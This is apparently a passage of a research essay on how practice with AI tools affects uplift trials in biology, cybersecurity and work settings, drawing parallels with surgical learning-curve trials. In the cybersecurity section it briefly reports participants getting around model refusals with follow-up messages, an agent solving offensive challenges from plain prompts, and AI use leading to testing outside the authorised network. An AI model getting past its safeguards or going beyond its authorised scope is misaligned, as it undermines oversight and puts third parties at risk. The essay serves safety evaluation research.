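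The comparison could also understate the value of practice, because months since sign-up are a poor measure of hours of serious work. Someone who signed up a year ago may have used Claude twice since, and a new user may have spent two years with another chatbot.

Tracking how people change over time removes fixed differences between groups. *Evolving with AI* (2026) did this with logs from software developers' code editors. The amount that AI users typed grew by an average of 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Gradual learning could produce this pattern, but the developers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been taking on more coding anyway. Typing more also may not mean getting more done, since AI can encourage longer code that does the same job.

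Random assignment over several months would be better. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) reports a six-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 66 firms, with access assigned at random. It focused on changes in work patterns, and workers in both arms could use other AI tools. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a study of sales and support staff at a technology firm, may be more useful because it tracks performance as well as use. It is due to finish at the end of 2026.

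Asking people how quickly they learned is easier but much less reliable. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 86% of respondents said they found it easy to adapt to AI coding assistants, and 88% thought they had become more productive. METR's developers also thought they had become faster, but they had not.

### Different ways of using the same assistant

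People can use the same tool so differently that hours of practice may be the wrong thing to measure. In an Anthropic trial, 52 software engineers did the same coding task and then took a quiz on it. The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
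| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The slowest group took about 60% longer than the fastest. The fastest group also learned little, which might not matter in a short task but could if people later have to fix their own mistakes. With two to seven people in each group, one unusual engineer could change any of these averages. The engineers also chose how to work, so the better approaches may have attracted better engineers. The table is useful as a list of behaviours to look for in recordings, but not as evidence that teaching one of them would raise performance.

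### A starting range for the learning curve

Together, the usage records and the physicians' results suggest planning for a gain of about 5 percentage points from a few months of regular use. The true gain could be zero, and the physicians' results are compatible with nearly 20 points. The time constant is even less certain, so a designer should check whether the plan would still work if the time constant were 20 hours or 300.

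The 5 points come from tasks at which people succeed fairly often, or score well even without AI. They can't simply be added to a 5% success rate on a difficult laboratory task, where the same improvement in skill might add far fewer points, or might let people finish who would otherwise fail.

These studies haven't settled the matter, which is unsurprising given the sample sizes required. Suppose a trial had four equal groups, practised and unpractised users with and without AI, and success rates near 50%. It would need about 12,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in uplift between practised and unpractised users, or about 800 for a 20-point difference. Finding no significant difference by experience in a trial of 50 people is therefore little evidence that there isn't one.

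### Whether better models flatten the curve

All of these estimates could go out of date quickly. Participants in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Some people expect better models and agents to require less skill from the user, so beginners would start closer to the plateau or reach it sooner. Others expect the gap between skilled users and beginners to widen because skilled users can get more out of a more capable system.

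Evidence that people need less skill to use AI comes mainly from tasks that AI can largely do alone. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues, 2026) randomised access to an AI assistant and gave those who got it a brief tutorial. People who used the assistant intensively did well regardless of how much time and effort they put in themselves. The assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less education, but the gap returned when they worked without AI. In a follow-up exercise, intensive users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the original task.

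Agents can also reduce the amount of conversation a task takes. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, its programming agent, had one human prompt. Those users may still have needed skill, since people who choose an agent may already know how to write complete instructions. Designers can also build some of the skill into the software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a diagnostic system in which the clinician and the AI assess a case independently before the AI combines their conclusions, so the clinician doesn't have to work out when to ask for a second opinion.

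The results differ when people have to build on the AI's work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 59 computer science students wrote a program and then extended it. Agents hid differences in the students' background skill and gave them useful code at first, but the students understood that code less well, which made it harder to extend. Agent users needed about half as many prompts as chatbot users in the first task (5.8 vs. 11.6) but more in the second (6.8 vs. 4.7). The students had been coding with AI for an average of 16 months, so the study is better evidence about programming knowledge than about how beginners learn to use agents.

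*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that skill with AI still improves results. Participants studied a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. The model helped on average, but some people gained much more than others. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who would gain, while grades and prior knowledge did not. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* pointed instead to technical experience, but it relied on self-reported familiarity with AI. In Anand's trial, giving participants maps of the subject's main concepts made their results more equal, so some of the advantage of skilled users may come from structure that a trial could provide to everyone.

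None of these results shows whether the value of practice is rising or falling as models improve. To find out, researchers would need to test beginners and practised users on the same task with both an older and a newer model, and see whether the gap between the two groups is narrower with the newer one. It probably will be for tasks that the AI can finish alone, because a beginner can paste in the question and use the answer. When a person has to do part of the work by hand, they still have to notice what went wrong and describe it well enough for the AI to help, and practice at that could remain valuable even with a much better model.

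## Checking biology and cybersecurity uplift trials for the effect of practice

Few uplift trials in biology or cybersecurity have recorded how well their participants could use AI. Hong and colleagues went further than most. Before randomly assigning participants to groups, they gave everyone four hours of training, which included exercises on writing prompts, uploading images and documents, and guarding against invented answers. None of the exercises used examples from the study. The researchers also asked participants how useful and easy to use they found language models, but report no test of how well participants used them. The training therefore gave everyone some exposure to AI but did not ensure any particular level of skill.

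AI access made no clear difference to completing the core tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the effect of AI access might be anywhere from reducing a novice's chance of success by a quarter to more than doubling it. The trial could not have detected an effect of practice on its main outcome. Four people in the AI arm completed the core tasks, so if better use of the AI had raised the arm's success rate by half, only two more would have finished.

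### Earlier experience with AI

Hong and colleagues tested whether people who reported more experience with language models gained more from AI access. They tested this only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The result was not statistically significant (P = 0.12), and the estimated effect was that more experienced users gained less. For each additional standard deviation of reported experience (roughly, a typical distance from the average), the odds of success were 35% higher in the control arm and 22% lower in the AI arm.

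| Self-reported AI experience | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 47.8% | 73.9% | 26.1 |
| Average | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 |
| One standard deviation above average | 62.5% | 63.3% | 0.8 |

Chance could easily have produced this pattern, so it isn't good evidence that practice reduces uplift. But the confidence interval also makes a large effect in the other direction unlikely. Even at its most favourable end, uplift would be only about 6 points higher in the bottom row than in the top one, assuming experience made no difference without AI. If self-reported experience were a good measure of tool proficiency, this would be fairly strong evidence that proficiency didn't matter much for cell culture.

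But self-reports are a crude measure, and random error in a measure tends to make its apparent effect smaller. A real benefit of proficiency could therefore look like a weak benefit of experience.

The cell culture task was also unlikely to show an effect of practice. More than half of the control arm succeeded without AI, and people in the AI arm had little trouble getting usable step-by-step instructions. Skill with the tool might have mattered more on a DNA assembly task, where the AI arm struggled much more to get accurate answers, but too few people succeeded at that task for a comparison.

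Eight weeks of work may also have reduced differences in skill from earlier experience. Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their 39 sessions totaled 156 laboratory hours. If they spent a quarter of that time with the AI, each had 39 hours of practice. With a time constant of 20 hours, that would close 86% of the gap between a beginner and the plateau, leaving little of those differences by the end. With a time constant of 300 hours, it would close only 12% of the gap.

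Even with a perfect measure and a better task, a trial of 153 people could reliably detect only a very large difference in uplift. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, the test had an 80% chance of reaching significance only if uplift differed by at least about 41 points between people one standard deviation above average and people one standard deviation below.

### Heavy use and skilled use

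Each person's total use in the AI arm ranged from almost no tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) to 1.4 million over the trial, and 40% of people never uploaded an image. Neither tokens per session nor image uploads predicted success at cell culture. The odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session was 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73). Given the AI arm's 68.8% success rate, that interval is compatible with heavier users succeeding anywhere from 61% to 86% of the time. For image uploads, the odds ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52).

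Hong and colleagues take these results as evidence that more use doesn't simply lead to more success. They suggest that using the models well may take more prompting skill than participants acquired in the training and the trial. That is plausible, but the number of tokens doesn't measure skill, so the results would look much the same if skill made no difference.

Suppose two people's cell cultures are dying. One uploads a clear photograph, lists every step so far and finds the cause in three messages. The other gives no details and needs 40 messages to get the same answer. The second person uses the AI far more because they are worse at using it. People also ask more questions when their work is going badly and stop once they succeed, so failure can cause heavy use. But motivated people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. These effects could cancel out, leaving no relationship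 between use and success even if skilled use helped a lot.

Image uploads have the same problem. A good photograph can help a model identify a fault, but someone who uploads 50 poor ones may just be stuck. The chat logs could be better evidence, since they record what people asked, how much context they gave and what they did after a wrong answer.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI arm also became less convinced that the AI was helping, while the control arm became more confident that AI would have helped them. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI arm's loss of confidence to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the tasks. If practice had been making the AI much more useful, people should have noticed, so this is mild evidence against a large gain from practice during those weeks. The evidence is only mild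 because people who get better at spotting errors may think less of a tool while using it better.

### When a model does better without its user

On computer-based tasks, researchers can also compare AI users with the model working alone. The 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tackled eight sets of biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Ten of the novices had no science background and worked on many problems over two months, alternating between working with and without AI access. The other 47 had programming experience and typically did one coding task each, either with or without AI access.

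All 57 participants were novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts. The study doesn't report their results separately, and it describes no AI training for the others.

AI access helped novices a great deal. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the average score was 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without. On several tests, though, the models alone scored higher than novices who used them.

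| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| Practical biology research (LAB-Bench) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 on average |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.278 | 0.107 on average, 0.211 for the best |

Anyone with access to a model can paste in a question and copy the answer. On the molecular biology test, novices who did that with a suitable prompt and model might have scored about 0.49 instead of 0.25. This suggests a large loss in elicitation, meaning that people got much less out of the models than the models could provide. A skilled user who corrected some of the model's mistakes would score higher than the model alone.

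But elicitation is not the only difference between the participants and the models in this comparison. The researchers gave the models a standard prompt built for the question format, while participants had to write their own. Participants also had to choose among several models without knowing which would do best, so comparing them with the best-scoring model relies on information they didn't have. Most of the people on the written tests were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, which may have reduced their effort.

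Other differences worked in the novices' favour. A few participants found questions from two of the tests online, including Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat every model. On a long virology task, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper but left the models to find the literature themselves. Some models refused to answer and scored zero. The participants' instructions for one part left out a requirement that accounted for three of its ten marking criteria, so the researchers marked people and models differently.

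Part of the gap probably comes from people trusting the models too little. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Knowing when to trust an answer is part of tool proficiency, but it may not take long to learn. Telling participants to accept the model's answer unless there is clear evidence against it would take a minute and might recover some of the lost points without any practice. It could also lower scores on tasks where the model is often wrong.

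The gap also varies between tests, which is another reason not to attribute all of it to inexperience. Novices with AI matched the average model on human pathogens but scored about half as high as the models on molecular biology. Low tool proficiency could contribute to both results, but it doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger on molecular biology.

For the ten people who worked for two months, the study could have plotted a learning curve by comparing their first AI-assisted problems with their last. It plots progress within each problem instead. Scores with AI generally rose as people kept working, while scores without it barely changed. Those gains came from improving the answer to one problem, so they don't show whether people got better at using AI from one problem to the next.

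### Hands-on skill, model errors and rare successes

Chan and colleagues contrast this study with Hong and colleagues' trial and conclude that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The risk ratios are about 3.4 for the computer-based problems and 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. The participants, time limits and models also differed, so practice could account for some of the difference in uplift.

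Hands-on skill is a simpler explanation. A model can answer a written question by itself, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the instructions. Participants in both arms of Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Better prompting would do little for someone who has the right instructions but can't follow them.

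The models' errors also mattered. On the DNA assembly task, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but they weren't much quicker to request the right ones. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. An experienced AI user might have caught some of these mistakes by asking a second model or checking a database, so the effect of the errors may partly reflect inexperience. Still, a novice who doesn't know what a correct answer looks like will miss many errors, however well they write prompts.

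The low number of successes explains why the trial was inconclusive, but not why AI might have little effect. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that, by their later estimate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI arm did better on measures of partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

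These results are consistent with AI helping people get started and practical difficulties stopping many of them from finishing. They don't rule out inexperience with AI as another cause of the small effect, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect, while there is direct evidence of model errors and some direct evidence of practical difficulties.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days. Those who failed tried again, which brought the totals to four with AI and three without.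 Laboratory tests confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

If AI had no effect, the AI group would still do better on the first attempt by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The pilot's results are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

Romero-Severson and colleagues report no measure of participants' earlier AI use. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include helping them write another prompt. This supplied some of the tool skill that participants lacked, so the AI group's results don't show what beginners would have achieved without that help. Experts also helped the control group, which probably raised its success rate and made any uplift harder to see.

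Some difficulties had more to do with the product than with the user. In early sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and speech. Many found it distracting and went back to text, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the button error. However, its long, detailed answers slowed people down, though a practised user might have asked for shorter ones.

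From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance. In their view, formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments and recording the mistakes people make in each one, along with how they interact with the AI, to learn how uplift happens and where safeguards could interrupt it. Researchers could then turn the important steps into cheaper tests for new models.

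Detailed observation is especially useful for studying practice because it can show whether a person never uploaded a photograph or uploaded it and got a wrong answer, which a success rate can't. Hong and colleagues' trial also supports the concern about statistical power, because its results were still imprecise even though it was about 15 times as large.

But description can't replace a comparison between randomised groups. Trials randomise and recruit more people because people vary, and an observer who sees AI help one person can't tell whether that person would have succeeded anyway. Companies that tie deployment to risk thresholds also need a go/no-go answer, or at least an estimate of how large the uplift is, although Romero-Severson and colleagues reason that regulators and designers don't currently need a single answer of that kind.

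Their suggested sample size has a similar weakness. As a rule of thumb, they propose dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the AI group should contain about 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and researchers could learn little from a single success about how AI contributed to it.

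### Developers' own trials

AI developers often report uplift trials in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift among novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The paper also criticises earlier uplift trials for being very small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

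In groups of that size, one skilled AI user can change the result. Suppose the control group averages 20%. In an AI group of eight, seven beginners also average 20%, and one person who uses AI every day scores 60%. The AI group then averages 25%, a 1.25-fold uplift, even though the seven beginners did no better on average than the control group.

Developers have also tested specialists. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic reported expert scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a ratio of about 1.7. The control group's score limits how high the ratio can go, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that the newer model helped less. With a control score of 0.37, even perfect scores with AI would give a ratio of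 only 2.7.

Readers cannot tell from either ratio how much AI training the biologists received or how much they had used AI before, so a difference between the two trials could come from the users as well as the model.

### Newer models and agents in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence that a change of model can matter more than practice. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them with access to AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

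On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Technical people may well have used AI more, so if practice increased uplift, we would expect them to gain more than novices. But they also needed less help, and the difference could be due to chance. If half the participants were novices and success rates were near 50%, the margin of error on the 13-point difference would be about 31 points.

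Aguirre and colleagues sorted participants by technical skill, but their published summary includes no information about AI training or earlier AI use. Tool proficiency could matter in two of the reported results. Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack, which might reflect basic knowledge, motivation or both. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those, or one in five AI users, needed at least three follow-up messages to get around the model's safeguards. Someone familiar with the model might have done this faster.

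*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) describes RAND's test of a newer AI agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, on the same challenges. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that required no real cybersecurity knowledge, and intervened only when processes stopped responding. People in the original trial had eight hours and chatbots based on 2025 models.

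Practice could have produced a change that large only by raising success on the harder attacks from almost zero to 100%. None of the evidence from offices, hospitals or software projects suggests an effect that large. The 2025 trial is therefore badly out of date as an estimate of what novices can do with current AI, however well its participants used the chatbots they had.

The retest doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from using an agent instead of a chatbot. To find out, RAND would need to try the older models in an agent and the newer ones in a chatbot. Researchers who knew the challenges ran the agent, so the retest also wasn't a second uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues expect that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible given how simple their prompts were. But installing it and knowing to choose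 it over a chatbot take some tool proficiency, though chatbots can increasingly help with installation. Unlike the simulated targets, real ones may also have defenders who notice and respond to an attack.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent trial, found that people still contributed a great deal to penetration testing. In this work, people attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers formed 20 pairs of participants with similar testing experience, also considering their experience with language models, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. Everyone then spent eight hours on a copy of the same network. People with AI found more genuine weaknesses and reached more of the network, although the highest individual score came from someone without AI.

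Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself for the same amount of time, and it failed to gain access to any internal computer. This was a single reference run of one relatively accessible model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it doesn't establish what agents can do in general. It is still an informative contrast with RAND's retest, because RAND's challenges had definite solutions, while this task required people to choose which weaknesses to pursue, judge whether they had enough evidence and stay within the authorised part of the network.

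The 20 people with AI intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each. Their agents tended to follow similar lines of attack, and some interventions redirected the agents to parts of the network they would otherwise have missed. If people get better at steering agents with practice, uplift on open-ended tasks like this one could grow, even as uplift on simpler challenges comes to depend less on skill. More access to AI also led to more testing outside the authorised area, so a count of successful findings alone would overstate how well people were using AI.

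To find out whether experienced AI users gain more, the researchers would have to compare uplift between pairs with a lot of AI experience and pairs with little, but 20 pairs are too few for a precise answer. In Yu and colleagues' survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, AI use was widespread. If the trial's participants had similar habits, some of the control group had to work without a tool they normally relied on, which would inflate the uplift.

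A much larger competition gives only weak evidence about skill. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams with AI did considerably better than those without it, but lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower, which the organiser, Hack The Box, attributes partly to limited fluency with the tools. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and weaker teams may have lacked cybersecurity knowledge as well as practice with agents. A team's rank combines the two, which is a reason to measure them separately in a trial.

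## Deciding when to run the trial and whom to admit

When a trial starts and whom it admits largely determine how practised its participants will be. Surgical researchers have argued since the 1960s about when to start a trial.

### Randomising the first patient or waiting

The American physician Thomas Chalmers suggested in *When should randomisation begin?* (1968) that doctors use poorly tested new treatments only within randomised trials until they knew the effects. He later urged colleagues to "randomize the first patient", as Dickersin and Chalmers (2014) recount in *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)*. He argued on ethical grounds that when nobody knows whether a new operation is better than the old one, random assignment gives every patient a chance of getting the better one.

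Most surgical researchers would rather wait before running a trial of a new operation. Surgeons change the operation quickly at first, so a trial of an early version may be out of date by the time it ends. An early trial also tests surgeons who have hardly done the operation. But Neugebauer, Rath and colleagues argue in *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* (2017) that an inexperienced surgeon's results are the most uncertain, which makes randomising more necessary. That is a good reason to randomise early patients, but it doesn't make their results a good guide to how later patients will do. Neugebauer and colleagues suggest analysing patients from the learning phase separately.

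A team that waits too long to run a trial may find that doctors have already made up their minds. Surgeons took up keyhole removal of the gallbladder so fast that, according to Cook, much of the profession was convinced before the trials took place. An earlier trial had failed to get enough support. The main result of the later trials did not favour the keyhole operation, but it was already in general use. Researchers call this problem Buxton's law, which says that it is always too early to evaluate a technology properly, until suddenly it is too late. *NICE's early value assessment*, a commentary on how a British agency assesses new health technology, still uses the law to describe the agency's difficulty in timing its reviews.

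A late trial can still change practice. Surgeons used to treat angina by tying off an artery in the chest. About 20 years after the operation was introduced, two small trials found it no better than sham surgery, and surgeons largely stopped performing it.

Tracker trials are a proposed compromise. Researchers would randomise from the start, let surgeons refine the operation as they went, and account for each change in the analysis. In 2009 Cook knew of no complete example. *Managing clustering effects and learning effects in the design and analysis* (Conroy, Blazeby and colleagues, 2022) still described the design as very challenging in practice.

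### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI researchers already have the problem of starting too late. METR's second trial lost developers who refused to give up AI, and one who did take part finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Part of the reason was a belief that the tool helps, as with the gallbladder surgeons, and part was habit. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay. Both should help an uplift trial keep people in its control arm, but a short trial leaves little time for practice, so participants would need to have the skill already.

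The comparison does not extend to waiting for the technology to settle. Suppose people use a model for ten hours a week. If the time constant of their learning curve is 20 hours, they make 90% of their eventual gain in about five weeks. If it is 300 hours, they need 16 months, and by then the model will probably have a successor, so hardly anyone would reach the plateau while the model was still current.

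Medical devices are a closer parallel to AI tools than operations are. Manufacturers worry that a device will be outdated by the time its trial has results, since a trial takes at least two or three years. Neugebauer and colleagues advise investigators to anticipate changes to the device and classify them as substantial or not. An uplift team could do the same, for example by treating a tool as the same product after a minor update but as a new one after a move from chatbot to agent.

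However, people who switch models keep some of their skill. Someone who has learned to give one chatbot enough context and to check its answers can do the same with the next. A team can therefore test a new model, even before its release, on people who practised with older ones. It is less clear how much of that skill carries over from chatbots to agents.

An AI company also can't wait for users to become skilled if it needs the result to decide whether to release the model. This is a reason to start early, but it isn't Chalmers's, because participants don't benefit from doing better at a proxy task. An early trial with people who are still learning may lead surgeons to abandon a good operation, whereas in an uplift study it may make a dangerous model look safe. Uplift teams should start early, but with practised users if they want to know what a determined person could do.

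A tracker trial might suit AI better than it has suited surgery, because software can record which model version each person used. The team would need to keep recruiting after every release, so that each model had both new and practised users.

### Inexperienced surgeons or a worse operation

Corrigan and colleagues note that surgical trials are often criticised for differential expertise bias. Surgeons in these trials usually know the standard operation better than the new one. The best-known dispute concerns stomach cancer. In the standard D1 operation, surgeons remove the lymph nodes nearest the tumour. In the D2 operation, developed by Japanese surgeons, they also remove nodes further away. Japanese hospitals reported much better survival than Western ones, but their evidence came from records of past patients, not randomised trials.

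British and Dutch researchers then ran trials. *Patient survival after D1 and D2 resections for gastric cancer* (Cuschieri, Weeden and colleagues, 1999) reports long-term results for 400 British patients. Two reviews, *Lymph Node Metastasis of Gastric Cancer* and *Evolution in the surgical management of gastric cancer*, give the British complication rates and the results for 711 Dutch patients.

| | British D1 | British D2 | Dutch D1 | Dutch D2 |
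|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 28% | 46% | 25% | 43% |
| Deaths after surgery | 6% | 13% | 4% | 10% |
| Alive after five years | 35% | 33% | 45% | 47% |

The newer operation killed about twice as many patients in the short term, with no clear gain in five-year survival. Critics said that the surgeons were still learning it. The British trial gives them some support. Its surgeons watched videos and received a booklet, but nobody supervised them in the operating room. The 32 surgeons shared 200 patients assigned to D2 over seven years, or about six each, though they may have done others outside the trial. By the Japanese definition, a full D2 operation removes at least 26 nodes. Pathologists counted that many in only 46 of the 191 D2 patients with data, so many patients may have had less than the full operation. (The count also depends on how carefully the pathologist looks.)

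Cuschieri and colleagues blamed the operation itself. Its rules at the time called for removing the spleen and part of the pancreas when the tumour was in the middle or upper stomach. In the D2 arm, 57% of patients lost both organs, compared with 4% in the D1 arm. After adjustment for age, sex and stage of cancer, patients who lost both had a death rate about 50% higher than those who kept both. But surgeons decided whether to remove the organs partly by where the tumour was, so this comparison was not randomised. Cuschieri and colleagues also found that surgeons who entered more patients had no fewer deaths after surgery, but the average surgeon had so few D2 patients that this is weak evidence against a learning effect.

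The Dutch results are a better argument against the critics. A Japanese surgeon trained the Dutch surgeons and monitored their work, yet their complication rates were almost the same as the British ones. Either the training was not enough or inexperience was not the main problem.

*Learning Curve for D2 Lymphadenectomy in Gastric Cancer* points to an Italian study in which surgeons who had already operated on 25 patients had a complication rate of only 16.3%. However, *Survival results of a multicentre phase II study to evaluate D2 gastrectomy* attributes low complication rates to specialised centres, strict quality control and leaving the pancreas in place where possible. If the better-prepared surgeons were also doing a safer operation, their results can't show how much the preparation helped. The early verdict on D2 was incomplete in any case, because after 15 years fewer of the Dutch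 D2 patients than D1 patients had died of stomach cancer.

If the AI arm of an uplift trial did worse than expected, the same dispute would arise, with some people blaming the users and others the model. To resolve it, the team would need to have measured each person's skill at entry and recorded what they did with the AI.

### Learning during the trial

CLASICC, a British trial of bowel cancer surgery, shows what learning during a trial can look like. It enrolled 794 patients between 1996 and 2002 and assigned two-thirds of them to keyhole surgery, as Guillou, Quirke and Thorpe (2005) report in *Short-term endpoints of conventional versus laparoscopic-assisted surgery*. In 29% of keyhole operations, the surgeon had to abandon the keyhole approach and finish through a large incision. These patients had more complications.

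Surgeons converted 38% of laparoscopic operations to open surgery in the first year but only 16% in the sixth, according to *Short-term and medium-term clinical outcomes of laparoscopic-assisted and open surgery*. The overall rate of 29% therefore overstates how often they were converting by the end. Surgeons probably got better, but they may also have chosen patients more carefully.

Franks, Bosanquet and colleagues (2006), in *Short-term costs of conventional vs laparoscopic assisted surgery*, found that a completed keyhole operation and three months of care cost an average of £5,683 in the second year and £7,713 in the sixth. By the sixth year, surgeons may have been completing difficult operations that they would earlier have converted to open surgery, but the difference may also be due to chance.

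CLASICC balanced the two arms within each surgeon's patients, so a gifted surgeon could not give one arm an advantage. But surgeons were still learning one of the two operations, and the balancing did not correct for that.

In an uplift trial, the nearest equivalent of a conversion is a participant giving up on the chatbot and going back to search. A team could use the logs to count how often this happens each week. If the model hadn't changed, a falling rate would suggest that participants were learning. But practice could also raise the rate, because a practised user may recognise sooner when the chatbot isn't helping.

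### How many cases are enough

Many surgical trials try to exclude beginners by requiring a minimum number of past operations. One hernia trial that Cook describes required ten keyhole repairs and five more under supervision. ROLARR, a trial of robotic surgery, required 30 operations for rectal cancer, including ten of each kind under study (Marshall, Holloway and Brown, 2011, *Statistical issues in the design of randomised surgical trials*).

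The experience thresholds that trials set for surgeons often have little evidence behind them. COST, a colon cancer trial, admitted surgeons after 20 keyhole operations. *The SAGES MASTERS program presents*, a guide to key papers on bowel surgery, calls that threshold relatively arbitrary. A later analysis of 900 operations put the learning curve at 55 cases for the right side of the bowel and 62 for the left. *Multidimensional analysis of the learning curve for laparoscopic colorectal surgery* cites another study that put it at 11 to 15. After 20 operations, COST's surgeons had either finished learning or were about a third of the way through, depending on which estimate is right. Conroy and colleagues reviewed 28 official guidance documents and found no advice on how to select the people who deliver the treatment.

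Surgeons disagree just as widely. In *A Questionnaire Elicitation of Surgeons' Belief about Learning within a Surgical Trial*, Cook, Ramsay and colleagues (2012) asked surgeons how many shoulder tendon repairs a trainee needs to do to become proficient, and 52 (58%) replied. The median answer was 17 for open surgery, with a range of 5 to 50, and 35 for keyhole surgery, with a range of 10 to 100. The median for keyhole surgery was 32 among surgeons who did keyhole repairs and 42 among those who didn't, so a threshold based on expert opinion depends partly on which experts the team asks.

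The surgeons also expected trainees to differ. On average, they thought a quarter would be proficient at keyhole repair by 23 cases and another quarter would need more than 50. If they are right, a threshold of 35 would admit some trainees who aren't yet proficient and reject others who already are.

Hours of AI use are an equally doubtful threshold. People need about 32 hours of practice to make 80% of their eventual gain if the time constant is 20 hours, and about 480 if it is 300. A 50-hour requirement could be more than enough or far too little.

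### Measuring AI proficiency at entry

Self-ratings are a poor measure of people's skill with AI, though they are the cheapest to collect. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of existing measures, combined three correlations between self-rated and tested AI literacy and got 0.055, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If that figure is right, and both measures follow a bell curve, admitting the half of applicants with the highest self-ratings would produce a group with about 52% of its members from the top half on the test, compared with 50% if applicants were chosen at random. All three correlations come from one research programme, so the true figure could be higher. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-reports and objective measures.

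Self-reports can miss improvement too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a workshop that improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Their self-ratings barely changed and did not predict how they used the model or how well they did on the task.

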